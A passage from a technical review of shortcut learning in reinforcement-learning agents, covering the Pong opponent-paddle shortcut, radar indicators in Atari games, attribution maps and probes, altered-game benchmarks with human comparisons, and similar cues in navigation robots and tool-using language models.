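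This probably isn't what happened. A frozen opponent has less time to reach the agent's shots, so more of them should score, even if they are poorly aimed. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* also says that a DQN agent couldn't return the ball when the opponent was hidden. But none of the papers reports the share of balls that agents returned, which would settle the question and is easy to count.

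Locating the ball by the opponent's paddle works almost perfectly in the original game, so one could argue that it is legitimate too. Dillies and colleagues respond that the ball's position and velocity determine where the agent needs to be, whoever the opponent is, while the paddle is informative only because this particular opponent follows the ball. So if the opponent changes its behaviour, only a policy based on the ball will keep returning it. How much this matters depends on whether the designer wants an agent that can return a ball or one that can beat this opponent.

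### Repetitions of the finding

The papers on the Pong finding have overlapping authors, mostly at TU Darmstadt, and report no independent replication or published dispute. However, the failure is not peculiar to one group's training code. Blüml and colleagues took their DQN, M-DQN and C51 agents from another team's public collection, and the DQN and M-DQN agents had drops about as large as those of the PPO agents the team trained itself.

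Dillies and colleagues found that the same correlation can cause errors in a method that isn't an agent. Their program, COMET, tries to reconstruct a game's rules by searching for short formulas that predict how each value in the console's memory changes. They gave it about 8,000 steps of Pong from one game played by a person. It correctly identified the memory cells for the ball's speed, but it also produced a rule that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed.

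That formula is right at most steps because the opponent usually keeps up with the ball. The true rule, which compares the two heights, is more complicated, so the search selected the wrong one. The researchers propose letting the program change the ball's speed and check whether this directly changes the paddle's movement. COMET's mistake adds no evidence about agents' scores, but it suggests that the problem comes partly from the limits of what can be learned from ordinary play, regardless of the learning method.

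### How closely Pong resembles a radar

The opponent's paddle is like a radar blip in that it gives an accurate reading of where something else is, and an agent can act on this reading without locating the object itself. But there are several differences:

| | Opponent's paddle in Pong | Radar blip |
|---|---|---|
| Why it matches the object | It chases the object | The game draws both from the same position |
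| Accuracy | Very high, with a small delay | Exact, apart from rounding |
| Role in the game | Returns the ball | None, apart from giving information |
| Scale | Same as the ball's | Much smaller than the main screen |
| Objects off the main screen | None during a rally | Often visible only on the radar |

For a tester, the most important difference between the paddle and a radar blip is that the paddle takes part in the game. Freezing the paddle changes how the opponent plays, so it could change the best strategy as well as the information on the screen, while moving a blip changes only the information. A conflict test on a radar would avoid the argument about aiming, because a player never needs to hit a shot past a blip.

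A drop in score after removing a radar would be harder to interpret than the drop in Pong, because an agent can play Pong well without knowing where the opponent is but may need a radar to find distant enemies.

The Pong results show that common training methods can produce agents that depend on a stand-in for an object, even when the object is visible. They don't predict how often this happens in games with a radar.

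### No published scores with the radar removed

HackAtari has been able to remove the radar from Chopper Command and RoboTank since at least 2025, when Blüml and colleagues listed no_radar among its options for both games. None of these papers reports an agent's score with that option on. The study that found the Pong shortcut tested agents on nine games, the main comparison in the first HackAtari paper covers eight, and Blüml and colleagues covered seventeen, but none of those games has a radar. The papers also contain no study of the radar in BattleZone or the scanner in Defender, a side-scrolling shooter with a small map of the surrounding area.

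The scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how agents behave without the radar, so their absence doesn't show whether agents pass or fail the test. Blüml and colleagues chose games for which trained agents were publicly available, and they mostly wanted changes that make a game easier for people, while removing a radar makes it harder.

Testing Chopper Command and RoboTank with and without the radar would take little compute. Each agent in that study played about 1,500 games, 30 on each of 50 versions, and this test would add four versions, or 120 games per agent. If no trained agents were available, new ones would have to be trained, which took four to six hours each for most of the study's PPO agents. Most of the extra work would go into the controls and the conflict edits.

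## What attribution maps and network internals can show

Conflict edits take time to write, so it helps to know in advance which parts of the screen an agent responds to. An attribution map roughly marks the areas of a single frame that most affect the network's output. Researchers can also look inside the network for signals that correspond to particular objects. Either method may reveal an indicator that the tester overlooked, but neither can establish by itself that the agent relies on it.

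### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make a map as follows:

1. Run the network on a frame and record its raw score for each action, before it converts these scores into probabilities.
2. Blur a small patch around one pixel and leave the rest of the frame sharp.
3. Run the network again and record the new scores.
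4. Calculate how far the scores moved.
5. Repeat this for every fifth pixel across and down, and colour the frame by the results.

The brightness of the map at position (i, j) is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(o) - u(o_{ij}) \rVert^2,$$

where u is the list of raw scores, o is the original frame and $o_{ij}$ is the frame with a blur at (i, j). A frame of 80 by 80 pixels needs 16 × 16 = 256 blurred versions. The same steps can produce a second map for the network's estimate of future reward.

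The researchers blur the patch because a grey square would add edges that the network might respond to. But blurring fades small objects more than large ones. With their blur, which has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, a blip one pixel across keeps about 2% of its contrast at the centre of the patch, while the middle of an aircraft 8 pixels wide and 4 high keeps about 40%. A map can therefore exaggerate an agent's dependence on a radar. The patch is also wide enough to cover several neighbouring blips at once.

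### Tracing the output backwards

Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This takes one backward pass through the network instead of hundreds of forward passes. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, but it divides up the output itself. It starts with the score of an action and shares it among the neurons in the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. It then repeats this, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels:

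$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron j and $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron i to it.

These methods can give different answers for the same network. The linear network from the first worked example receives the tank's position and an indicator three times as strong, with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. With the tank at +10, the inputs are 10 and 30:

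| Method | Tank | Indicator | Indicator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Relevance propagation | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Deleting each input, with the squared measure above | 0.5 | 40.5 | 99% |

All three attribution methods rank the indicator first, so any of them would flag it as a candidate. But their attribution shares can't replace the weight measured by a conflict test, which is 0.9 here. Only relevance propagation matches that weight, and it isn't guaranteed to do so in a nonlinear network.

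### Finding candidates

Greydanus and colleagues tested their method on agents with a known shortcut. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. These pixels showed an expert agent's most probable action. They trained some networks with these hints to copy the expert, and trained control networks with random values in the same pixels. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps clearly distinguished the groups, because the agents trained with real hints responded to the hint pixels.

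The maps also helped some non-experts. When 31 students compared a Breakout agent from each group, 35.5% picked the control agent as more robust after watching only video, and 58.1% did so after seeing the maps. About a quarter still chose the agent that used the hints.

An attribution map can also suggest an indicator that nobody planted. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents appeared to track the corridors instead of Pac-Man. Pac-Man eats the dots along its path, so empty corridors show where it has been. A tester who considered only the moving characters as possible cues would have missed this.

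### The same three bright spots in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attribution maps for the PPO and DQN agents that failed at Pong against an invisible opponent highlighted the ball and both paddles. These maps do not show that the agents track the ball and aim past the opponent, even though a person playing Pong would watch the same three objects.

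An attribution map shows how strongly the output depends on each area of the screen, but not what the network does with the information there. One policy might line up its paddle with the ball and use the opponent's position to decide where to aim. Another might line up its paddle with the opponent's and use the ball only for timing. Blurring the ball or either paddle would change the output of both policies, so both could produce the same map.

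Delfosse and colleagues make the same point about CoinRun, where attribution maps don't reveal that an agent is heading for the end of the level instead of the coin. The decision tree revealed the symbolic agent's rule in Pong before anyone hid the opponent, so Blüml and colleagues go a little too far when they say that altering the game is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. For the pixel agents, though, the altered games provided the decisive evidence.

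The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied had a very different map. The agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. While the ball approached, the map showed little except the agent's paddle. After the winning shot, it showed mainly the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploited the game's predictability and had overfitted to this opponent.

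*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, 2019) describes a Pong agent with such a strategy, which averaged a perfect 21 points over 100 games by hitting the ball only once in each rally. But the dark ball in the other agent's map is weak evidence of such a strategy. That agent had a memory, and the method blurs only the newest frame, so the agent could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames. A further test in the same paper found that its output was most sensitive to changes in its memory just before the ball reached the paddle. Starting rallies from unusual positions would be a better test, because an agent that replayed a fixed series of actions would miss the ball.

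The ball's brightness on the map after the winning shot is also easy to misread. Neither paddle can affect the outcome by then, so the ball influences the agent's movements but not its score.

An important area can also be dark on the map because the agent has a substitute for it. If an agent can use either an aircraft's picture or its blip, both could be dark, because blurring one leaves the other intact.

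### Testing the stories that people tell about maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used attribution maps. Only three of the claims had further evidence, and in one case that evidence was more maps. The researchers then tested three claims of their own by changing the game state and making new maps.

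In Breakout, players use a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The attribution map was bright around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers moved the whole brick pattern sideways, the brightness didn't reliably move with the tunnel and depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

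In attribution maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The agent might have been using the score to tell how far along a memorised route it was, much as agents in Sonic could use the timer. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which changes to it would do the most harm.

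The third claim was based on watching the maps, where enemies in Amidar seemed brighter when they were close to the player. In 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their brightness. A simple log of distances was enough to show that viewers had largely imagined the pattern.

The tunnel and enemy tests are also limited because they measured how the map changed, not what the agent did. An agent might still aim at tunnels even if the map doesn't follow them. Recording where the agent sends the ball after the tunnel moves would show this directly.

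### Following attention through training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tries to make attribution maps less dependent on a viewer's impressions. Its method adds up the relevance of the pixels in each object and averages the totals over 50 frames to produce what the paper calls an attention profile. The frames stay the same throughout training, so a change in the profile must come from the network, not from an object's size or colour.

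The Breakout experiment shows how a map can lead to a useful test. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in DQN and its relative QR-DQN, but only about 20% in PPO and A2C, another method that adjusts action probabilities directly. If these differences reflected real dependence, changing the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN more. Recolouring the bricks caused those two to fail almost completely and had little effect on PPO and A2C. As a control, recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and wall had little effect on any of the agents.

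A custom version of Pong included a second ball that earned the agents nothing but still received some of their attention. In trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it usually went for the one that received more of its attention, but sometimes went for the worthless one.

A third experiment involved redundant inputs, as in a radar game. An agent controlled a simulated arm and had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, so the agent could find them from its joint angles without looking at them, and it attended mostly to those angles. Agents trained with buttons in changing positions attended significantly more to the buttons (p = 0.009).

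The difference in attention fits the idea that the original agents depended on a redundant input, but it doesn't prove it. The agents with moving buttons averaged a score of −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the others, so some of the difference could be because they had learned the task poorly. Moving the buttons while one of the original agents was playing would be a more direct test.

According to the paper, attention profiles alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature, and they can miss relationships such as distances. The second limitation is serious for shortcut testing, because the rule in the symbolic Pong agent's tree was based on the distance between the paddles.

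### Object detectors inside a CoinRun agent

Analysing a network's internal layers can give more specific candidates for what an agent responds to than a map of the screen can. Researchers analysed a CoinRun agent trained with PPO for about two billion steps. They grouped the signals in a middle layer into a small number of features, then looked at the parts of game images that activated each feature most. Some features responded to coins, others to enemies or to buzzsaws, which kill the player.

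A feature that detects an object well may also respond to an indicator. For example, the feature that responded to coins also responded to one of the painted speed squares when the agent was moving right at full speed. A tester who labelled it "coin" from a few examples would miss this second response.

To check whether the agent used its buzzsaw feature, the researchers changed the network's weights so that later layers no longer received it. Over 10,000 levels, buzzsaw failures rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the feature helped the agent avoid buzzsaws. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, buzzsaw failures rose to 32.20%. Removing the feature had only about 39% of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

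Attribution to internal features also becomes ambiguous when two cues always appear together, as the coin and a long wall do at the end of a CoinRun level. Suppose the agent's estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its estimate would be the same in every ordinary level, but the attributions would suggest that the wall raises the estimate in the first case and lowers it in the second.

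These methods may work less well on Atari agents. The researchers judged about 20% of features to be interpretable on average in CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels, compared with about 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, but they suggest that clear object detectors are less likely to form in a game that varies little.

### The Minecraft agent that attacked a villager

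VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters, learned first from videos of people playing and then through reinforcement learning. It usually begins a game by chopping down a tree. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes and used invisible blocks to keep the villager under the leaves. VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes.

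One possible explanation comes from gradient maps, in which VPT seemed to respond more to a distant tree's foliage than to its trunk. It may have used leaves as an indicator of where to find wood. The villager test is similar to a conflict test, because the leaves are present but the trunk isn't. But the villager's brown clothes also resemble a trunk, so the test can't separate their effect from that of the leaves. Testing a villager in another colour, and a brown villager without leaves, would show which cue mattered.

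The researchers also switched off 8,192 internal signals one at a time and measured the effect on VPT's probability of attacking. Switching off a signal made a meaningful difference only when VPT was uncertain, not when the probability was close to 0% or 100%. A tester using this method on a radar agent should therefore include frames in which the agent is uncertain, because a confident agent may appear not to depend on any of its signals.

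### From a readable position to a used one

A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read a fact from a network's internal activity. To find out whether an agent represents an aircraft's position, the tester collects frames, records the activations h in one layer, and takes the true position z from the game's memory. The tester then fits

$$\hat{z} = w \cdot h + b$$

on some of the frames and checks its predictions on the rest. Accurate predictions mean that the layer contains information about the position in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

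If the object and the indicator always agree, a probe for the object's position may be relying on the indicator. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996, so a probe that used only the paddle could explain about 99% of the variation in the ball's height (0.996² ≈ 0.992). The probe needs frames in which the two positions vary independently, which the tester can make with the same edits as for a conflict test.

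Even if a probe decodes the object's position rather than the indicator's, this doesn't show that the agent uses it. Suppose one internal unit holds the tank's position, another holds the blip's, and the later layers use only the blip's. A probe would recover the tank's position perfectly, but the tank would have no influence on the agent's actions.

Editing the activations can show whether the information affects the agent's actions. To make the probe read a new position z′, the tester replaces h with

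$$h' = h + (z' - \hat{z})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

and lets the rest of the network choose an action. If the agent now aims at z′, and an edit of the same size in a random direction has no such effect, the edited signal influences its aim. If nothing changes, the result is less informative, because the network may hold the position in several places, as the CoinRun agent did with buzzsaws.

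It can also be hard to tell what an edit has changed. Jucys and colleagues took VPT's activations in front of a tree, subtracted its activations in an empty field, and added three times this difference to its activations while it played. VPT then punched when nothing was in front of it. When they subtracted the same amount instead, it failed to punch a tree directly in front of it. This shows that the difference affects attacking, but not that it represents a tree, since the two images differ in many ways. Adding it also stopped VPT from completing tasks it could do before.

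Probing a network and editing its activations can provide evidence about different things, as an experiment with the maze game Heist shows. The agent has to collect three coloured keys in order before it reaches a gem. A probe on one layer identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy. When researchers set the activations for a region of the maze to zero, the agent avoided that region, whichever object was there. This showed that the network used these activations to decide where to go, but it didn't show that the network used the target's identity, which the probe had detected.

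### Maps and probes propose, interventions decide

For a tester, the practical rule is to use maps and probes to choose the interventions, and to base the conclusion on the interventions. In Chopper Command, the choice could work like this:

| Finding | Possible explanation | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|
| The map is bright on the scanner | The agent aims by the blips, or only looks for distant aircraft | Move the blip of an aircraft that is in plain view |
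| The map is bright on the aircraft and its blip | Either could guide the aim | Put them in conflict |
| The map is dark on both | The agent can use either, or follows a habit | Hide both at once |
| A probe reads the aircraft's position | The position is available but may be unused | Edit the signal and record the aim |

Attribution maps from a few dozen frames, made with two different methods, should be enough for a first list of indicators to check. The tester should still check any indicator that is obvious from the game's design, even if no map highlights it.

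## Results across games, algorithms and other tasks

Pong is only one game, and its opponent's position is an unusually good indicator of the ball's position. The broadest evidence on altered games comes from Blüml and colleagues, who in May 2025 tested agents on 17 Atari games and had people play 15 of them. Most agents lost more than half of their lead over a random player in most of the altered games, while people usually improved. But only one alteration, freezing the opponent in Pong, was designed to separate an indicator from the object it shows. In the other clear cases, all outside Atari, agents have followed a teacher instead of looking for a goal, used wall colour to search houses, and chosen tools based on a tag in the prompt.

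### Seventeen games, with people for comparison

The researchers used 32 variations, one to four per game. They tested DQN, M-DQN, i-DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA and several object-centric agents, all trained only on the original games. Each agent played every version 30 times, ten on each of three seeds. It isn't clear whether the three seeds were always three separately trained agents, so some results may describe a single network.

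The team recruited the human players online. After excluding people who stopped playing or had technical problems, it had data from 128 players, with eight or nine per game. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. Players earned £7, plus up to £3 for high scores.

The table gives the performance change for people and for two of the algorithms, calculated from the average scores.

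| Game | What changed | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | The player's character looks different | +218% | −74% | −83% |
| Asterix | The player becomes Obelix | +1,509% | −58% | +7,064% |
| Bank Heist | Police always chase, but robberies earn more | −5% | −100% | −100% |
| Boxing | The player's boxer is red | +53% | −102% | −104% |
| Breakout | The paddle and ball are red | +32% | −99% | −75% |
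| Freeway | The cars stand still | +99% | −77% | +4% |
| Frostbite | The ice floes line up and stay still | +479% | −99% | −104% |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | +429% | −100% | −100% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | A different maze | −37% | −98% | −87% |
| Pong | The opponent freezes | +55% | −85% | −10% |
| River Raid | The player can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles | +1,355% | −97% | −93% |
| Seaquest | No enemies | +377% | −100% | −100% |
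| Space Invaders | The shields move by three pixels | +61% | −19% | −29% |
| Star Gunner | No mountains | +30% | −47% | +3% |

The fifteenth game, Bowling, is harder to interpret. With a different arrangement of pins, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but a random player scored 90 in that version, so the result counts as a loss. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper reports a random player's score in the original game as 63 but also quotes an earlier figure of 23. IMPALA's performance change is worse than −50% with either figure.

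IMPALA therefore lost more than half in 10 of the 15 games. By the same calculation, M-DQN did so in 12 games, PPO and i-DQN in 13 each, and DQN in 14. The SCoBots with decision trees lost less, with drops of under 30% in 9 of the 15.

People did worse only in Ms. Pac-Man and, very slightly, in Bank Heist. However, the comparison favours people in some ways. They had extra practice by the time they reached the variation, and they could read on the Freeway instruction page that all the cars would be stationary, while the agents had no warning. The averages are also rough because so few people played each game. In the Amidar variation, for example, people averaged 360 points, with a 95% interval from 52 to 930.

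### Large losses and high scores

An agent can lose a large percentage of its score and still outscore people. In Breakout, IMPALA's score fell by three quarters, from 303 to 76, when the paddle and ball turned red, while people's scores rose from 8 to 10. In Space Invaders, the lowest-scoring pixel agent reached 475 points after the shields moved, while people averaged 287.

In other games, people did play better than the agents. They averaged 7,540 points in the altered Frostbite, where no pixel agent averaged more than 198, and 2,431 in Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, where the best pixel agent scored 81. These results are stronger evidence that the agents had learned something narrow, because a beginner could still score points in the altered games.

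IMPALA also stayed above human level on average across the variations, despite its losses in 10 of 15 games, because of how the paper calculates the average. It divides an agent's lead over a random player by the lead that a professional tester had in the original game. In Boxing, the professional scored only 12.1. IMPALA scored −3 with a red boxer and 94 when the boxers swapped positions. Its average of 45.5 gave it nearly four times the professional's lead. A few results like this can keep the average above human level even if the agent scores zero in several other games.

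### Which variations test an indicator

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Many of the results support this if "shortcut" is meant broadly. But the variations test different things, and most can't show that an agent used one object to locate another.

| Kind of change | Examples | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the link between two objects | Pong | The agent used one to locate the other |
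| Changes colours or characters | Boxing, Breakout, Amidar | The agent can't recognise a familiar object with a new look |
| Changes positions or movement | Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man | The agent relied on a route, a rhythm or a fixed position |
| Removes enemies or changes the rules | Kangaroo, Seaquest, Bank Heist, River Raid | The agent's strategy no longer earns points |

The recolourings are the clearest examples of general fragility. In another River Raid variation, which changes only the game's colours, the score of PPO trained on pixels fell from 16,186 to 368, below a random player's 1,476. The scores of PPO agents that saw only binary masks of the detected objects barely changed, from 7,958 to 7,850, so the pixel agent's problem was in recognising what it saw. Such a failure is not evidence that the agent was following something else on the screen.

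Testers need to check even the recolourings before they attribute a failure to the agent. The pixel agents receive grey frames, in which two colours that look very different to a person can have almost the same brightness, so a red ball might be hard for them to see.

The effect of recolouring may also depend on the colour or the agent's training. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, DQN agents failed almost completely at Breakout when the bricks changed colour. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN agent scored 144, compared with 123 in the original game, though the intervals overlap widely. A tester who tried only one colour could easily misjudge how much DQN depends on the bricks.

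In Kangaroo, all six pixel-based algorithms fell from thousands of points to 81 or fewer when the monkeys were removed. The masked agents scored zero, so easier recognition didn't help. The failure probably comes from the reward, because an agent that gets its points by punching monkeys earns nothing once they are gone.

One variation of Freeway is not enough to judge which agents are robust, because two versions gave opposite results. When the cars stood still, PPO fell from 31 crossings to about 8 and M-DQN from 34 to less than 1, while IMPALA improved from 33 to 35. When the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, PPO and M-DQN rose to 39 and 40, while IMPALA dropped to 11. Some agents may wait for a car to pass and never move if it doesn't, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

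Fishing Derby, in which two players compete to catch fish, comes closest to Pong. The variation keeps half the fish on the left of the lake and half on the right. DQN, PPO and M-DQN had won their original games by 32 to 42 points but lost the altered ones by 90 or more. IMPALA still won by 27 and i-DQN by 20. The losing agents may have learned to lower their lines where fish usually swim instead of looking for the fish. This is only a guess, because the study has no human scores for Fishing Derby and didn't test other explanations.

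i-DQN coped well in Fishing Derby but lost 93% of its lead in Pong. Because results can differ this much between games, algorithms should not be ranked by how prone they are to shortcuts. An algorithm that does well in one game still has to be tested in others.

### The same pattern in rewritten games

In October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues reported similar results for 15 games in JAXtari. Seven of these were also in the 2025 study, and the eight new games include the racing game Enduro, the space shooter Phoenix and the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge. The team trained pixel-based PPO agents with three seeds for 10 million steps, then ran each agent ten times on the modified games without further training.

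Performance fell under most modifications and rarely improved. The earlier study overwrote an old console's memory, which could in principle have caused glitches that confused the agents. JAXtari changes the game's code directly and produces the same general pattern, which rules out that objection. Agents also learned the same narrow strategies in Kangaroo and Bank Heist in both collections.

The agreement is only partly independent, because the two teams overlap and the new study tested only PPO. Many JAXtari modifications also make the games harder or reward something else. For example, one strengthens gravity in Gravitar, another speeds up enemy bullets in Phoenix, and several penalise shooting. An agent should lose points under changes like these, whatever it learned.

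The paper also reports the average absolute performance change, which ignores whether scores rose or fell, and treats a value well above zero as a sign of consistent collapse. The signed changes are better evidence, because absolute values are never negative and ordinary variation is enough to push their average above zero. If half of an agent's results rose by 20% and half fell by 20%, the average change would be zero and the average absolute change would be 20%.

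A few of the modifications are relevant to indicator reliance. Besides the frozen and random opponents, Pong has an option that keeps the score at zero, which could reveal an agent that uses the scoreboard. The summary combines these with gravity, colours and all the other modifications, so its overall drop doesn't measure indicator reliance. In Tennis, lazy_enemy only slows the opponent, so it doesn't create the conflict that the Pong option of the same name does.

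### Following a teacher to the goal

An agent can also rely on another character that knows where to go. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) placed a learning agent in connected rooms with a second agent, the teacher. The goal was in a different corner each time, and the teacher always knew which corner and walked there. The learner earned reward only for reaching the goal, not for following the teacher.

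In one experiment, the learner saw only a square window about the size of a room. In the larger layouts, learners that could see the goal when it was inside the window finished no faster than learners that could never see it. Both groups had learned to find the teacher, stay close and follow it. This strategy also worked in a new layout of nine rooms, without further training.

When the researchers removed the teacher, the agent went to the goal only if it was already in view. Otherwise, it stayed in its starting room and waited for the teacher to appear. It had not learned to search the rooms, even though it had crossed them many times.

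The equal finishing times come from agents trained separately, with and without a visible goal. They show that seeing the goal helped little when a teacher was present, but not that agents ignored a goal they could see. The agent could still use a visible goal after the teacher had gone. Sending the teacher to the wrong corner while the correct one was visible would show whether the agent followed the teacher or the goal.

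Much like the scanner in Chopper Command, the teacher is useful mainly because it leads the agent to things beyond the visible area. Following the teacher made sense while it was present, but the agent had no other way to search. Borsa and colleagues fixed this by hiding the teacher with a probability that rose from 25% to 100% during training, and the resulting agent could finish the task alone.

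In an easier version, the learner saw the whole map. When the goal was also visible, adding a teacher did not change learning speed or final performance. This might mean the learner went straight to the goal, but a learner that followed the teacher could have finished just as quickly.

### Searching for a bed by looking for green walls

Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, deliberately made wall colour an indicator of room type. They trained a simulated robot to find objects, such as a bed or a fridge, in three-room houses using only a camera. In all 20 training houses, the bedroom had green walls, the kitchen red and the living room blue. Each target was always in the same type of room, so the robot could look for the right colour instead of learning to recognise the room itself.

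The researchers then tested it in houses with new layouts. To make sure that only the walls mattered, they gave every object of one type the same appearance and removed windows and wall decorations. The tests closely match the removal and conflict tests described earlier:

| Condition | Example when the target is a bed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual colours | Green bedroom | 68% success |
| Learned colour removed | Blue bedroom, no green room | 30% success |
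| Learned colour in the wrong room | Blue bedroom, green living room | Larger losses, often after a short search |

When no room had the learned colour, the robot explored much of the house before it failed. When another room had that colour, the robot tended to go straight there and end its search. In one example, the robot was looking for a bed but entered a green living room, stopped when it saw the sofa and never searched the bedroom.

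Unfamiliar walls can't fully explain this, because moving the learned colour to the wrong room hurt performance more than repainting several rooms in other colours. Confusion about new combinations alone would give the robot no reason to choose the room with the target's old colour. However, the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training seeds.

The researchers' remedy uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same numerical form. The robot already used CLIP to process its camera images. During training, the researchers altered each image's representation I by adding the difference between two descriptions:

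$$I' = I + 50\,(T_{\text{blue wall}} - T_{\text{green wall}}).$$

Each T is CLIP's representation of the words. The result should resemble the same room with blue walls instead of green. Three colours give six such differences, and the program picked one at random at every step, so colour was no longer a reliable guide to the room.

This required a different version of the robot's network. Without the remedy, that version's success rate fell from 45% in ordinary houses to 14% when the target's room changed colour. With the remedy, it fell from 39% to 30%, so the relative loss shrank from 69% to 23%. However, the remedy lowered success in ordinary houses by six percentage points and added about 2% to computing time.

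The improvement looks smaller next to the network from the first experiment. After the colour changed, that network lost more than half of its original success but still found the target in 30% of cases, the same as the network with the remedy. A tester who compares only the relative losses would miss this. The remedy also depends on knowing the shortcut in advance, because someone has to write the descriptions. Hoftijzer and colleagues acknowledge that randomising the wall colours directly may work just as well in a simulator that is easy to modify.

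### Choosing a tool by a tag in the prompt

The same problem can arise in agents that read text. Yang and colleagues trained language models to answer 500 factual questions, which usually require a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually require a Python program. In each experiment, they attached a short text to every question of one type. The text contained no information about the answer, but one version looked like a label from a web index.

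To test whether the agents used the label or the question to decide when to search, the researchers added the label to mathematics questions. An agent that relied on the question should ignore the label. On a set of school mathematics problems, the agents searched in 0.9% of cases without the label and 40.1% with it. On harder problems, the rate rose from 2.7% to 22.6%.

The label hardly changed accuracy on the school problems (83.0% with it, 84.4% without), because an agent can make a useless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have almost completely missed the shortcut. A different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, cut accuracy on the same problems from 93.4% to 81.6%.

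The label had matched the question type perfectly in training, but even in the strongest case, the agents didn't search on about 60% of the labelled problems. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers instead attached text that looked like computer code to the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. The models probably associated a web label with searching before this training, which made the link easier to learn.

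Adding code-like text to the mathematics questions didn't cause a comparable rise in needless Python use. The researchers attribute this to differences in how well the agents had learned each task. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. This explanation makes sense, because an agent that gains nothing from a tool is unlikely to learn to associate a cue with it. But it rests mainly on one pair of tasks, and searching the web differs from writing programs in many other ways.

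The researchers removed the effect by having a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. The search rate on the school problems then fell to 0.2%, with or without the label. A similar penalty would be hard to apply to radar use, because looking at a blip isn't a separate action that a judge can detect.

### Comparing the cases

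The table also includes the robot arms that Lu, Xia and colleagues trained, although they are the least direct case.

| Agent | Indicator | Intended object | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel agents in Pong, except IMPALA | Opponent's paddle | Ball | Freeze the opponent | Lose 70% to 93% of their lead |
| Agent in connected rooms | Teacher | Goal | Remove the teacher | Reaches only goals already in view |
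| House-searching robot | Wall colour | Room containing the target | Repaint that room | Success falls from 68% to 30% |
| Robot arm | Gripper readings | Target in the camera image | Compare with camera-only training | 15.8% worse with the readings |
| Language model with tools | Tag in the prompt | The question itself | Add the tag to school mathematics problems | Searches rise from 0.9% to 40.1% |

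These cases can't show how often agents learn to follow an indicator. Researchers planted the wall colours and the tags because they expected these to mislead agents, and others may have tried similar set-ups, found nothing and not published. The 17-game study is less selective, but its researchers chose the variations for the human comparison partly because most agents did badly on them. Only one of those variations was designed to test whether agents follow an indicator.

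The cases also differ in what the agent could see. The teacher and the wall colours were most useful when the goal or target was out of sight, as a radar is for distant enemies, so relying on them made sense, at least in training. In Pong and the tool experiment, the agent could see the ball or the whole question and could still be misled. Those two cases are the better guide to whether a Chopper Command agent would aim by a radar blip when the aircraft itself is visible. Their results range from a near-total loss to an effect on fewer than half of the decisions.

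## Training agents that depend less on one indicator

A designer who finds that an agent aims by its radar can retrain it, but first has to decide what the agent should do instead. Three retrained Chopper Command agents might all hit a visible aircraft with the scanner switched off, yet behave differently in other situations:

| Agent | Blip in the wrong place, aircraft in view | Aircraft beyond the edge of the screen |
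|---|---|---|
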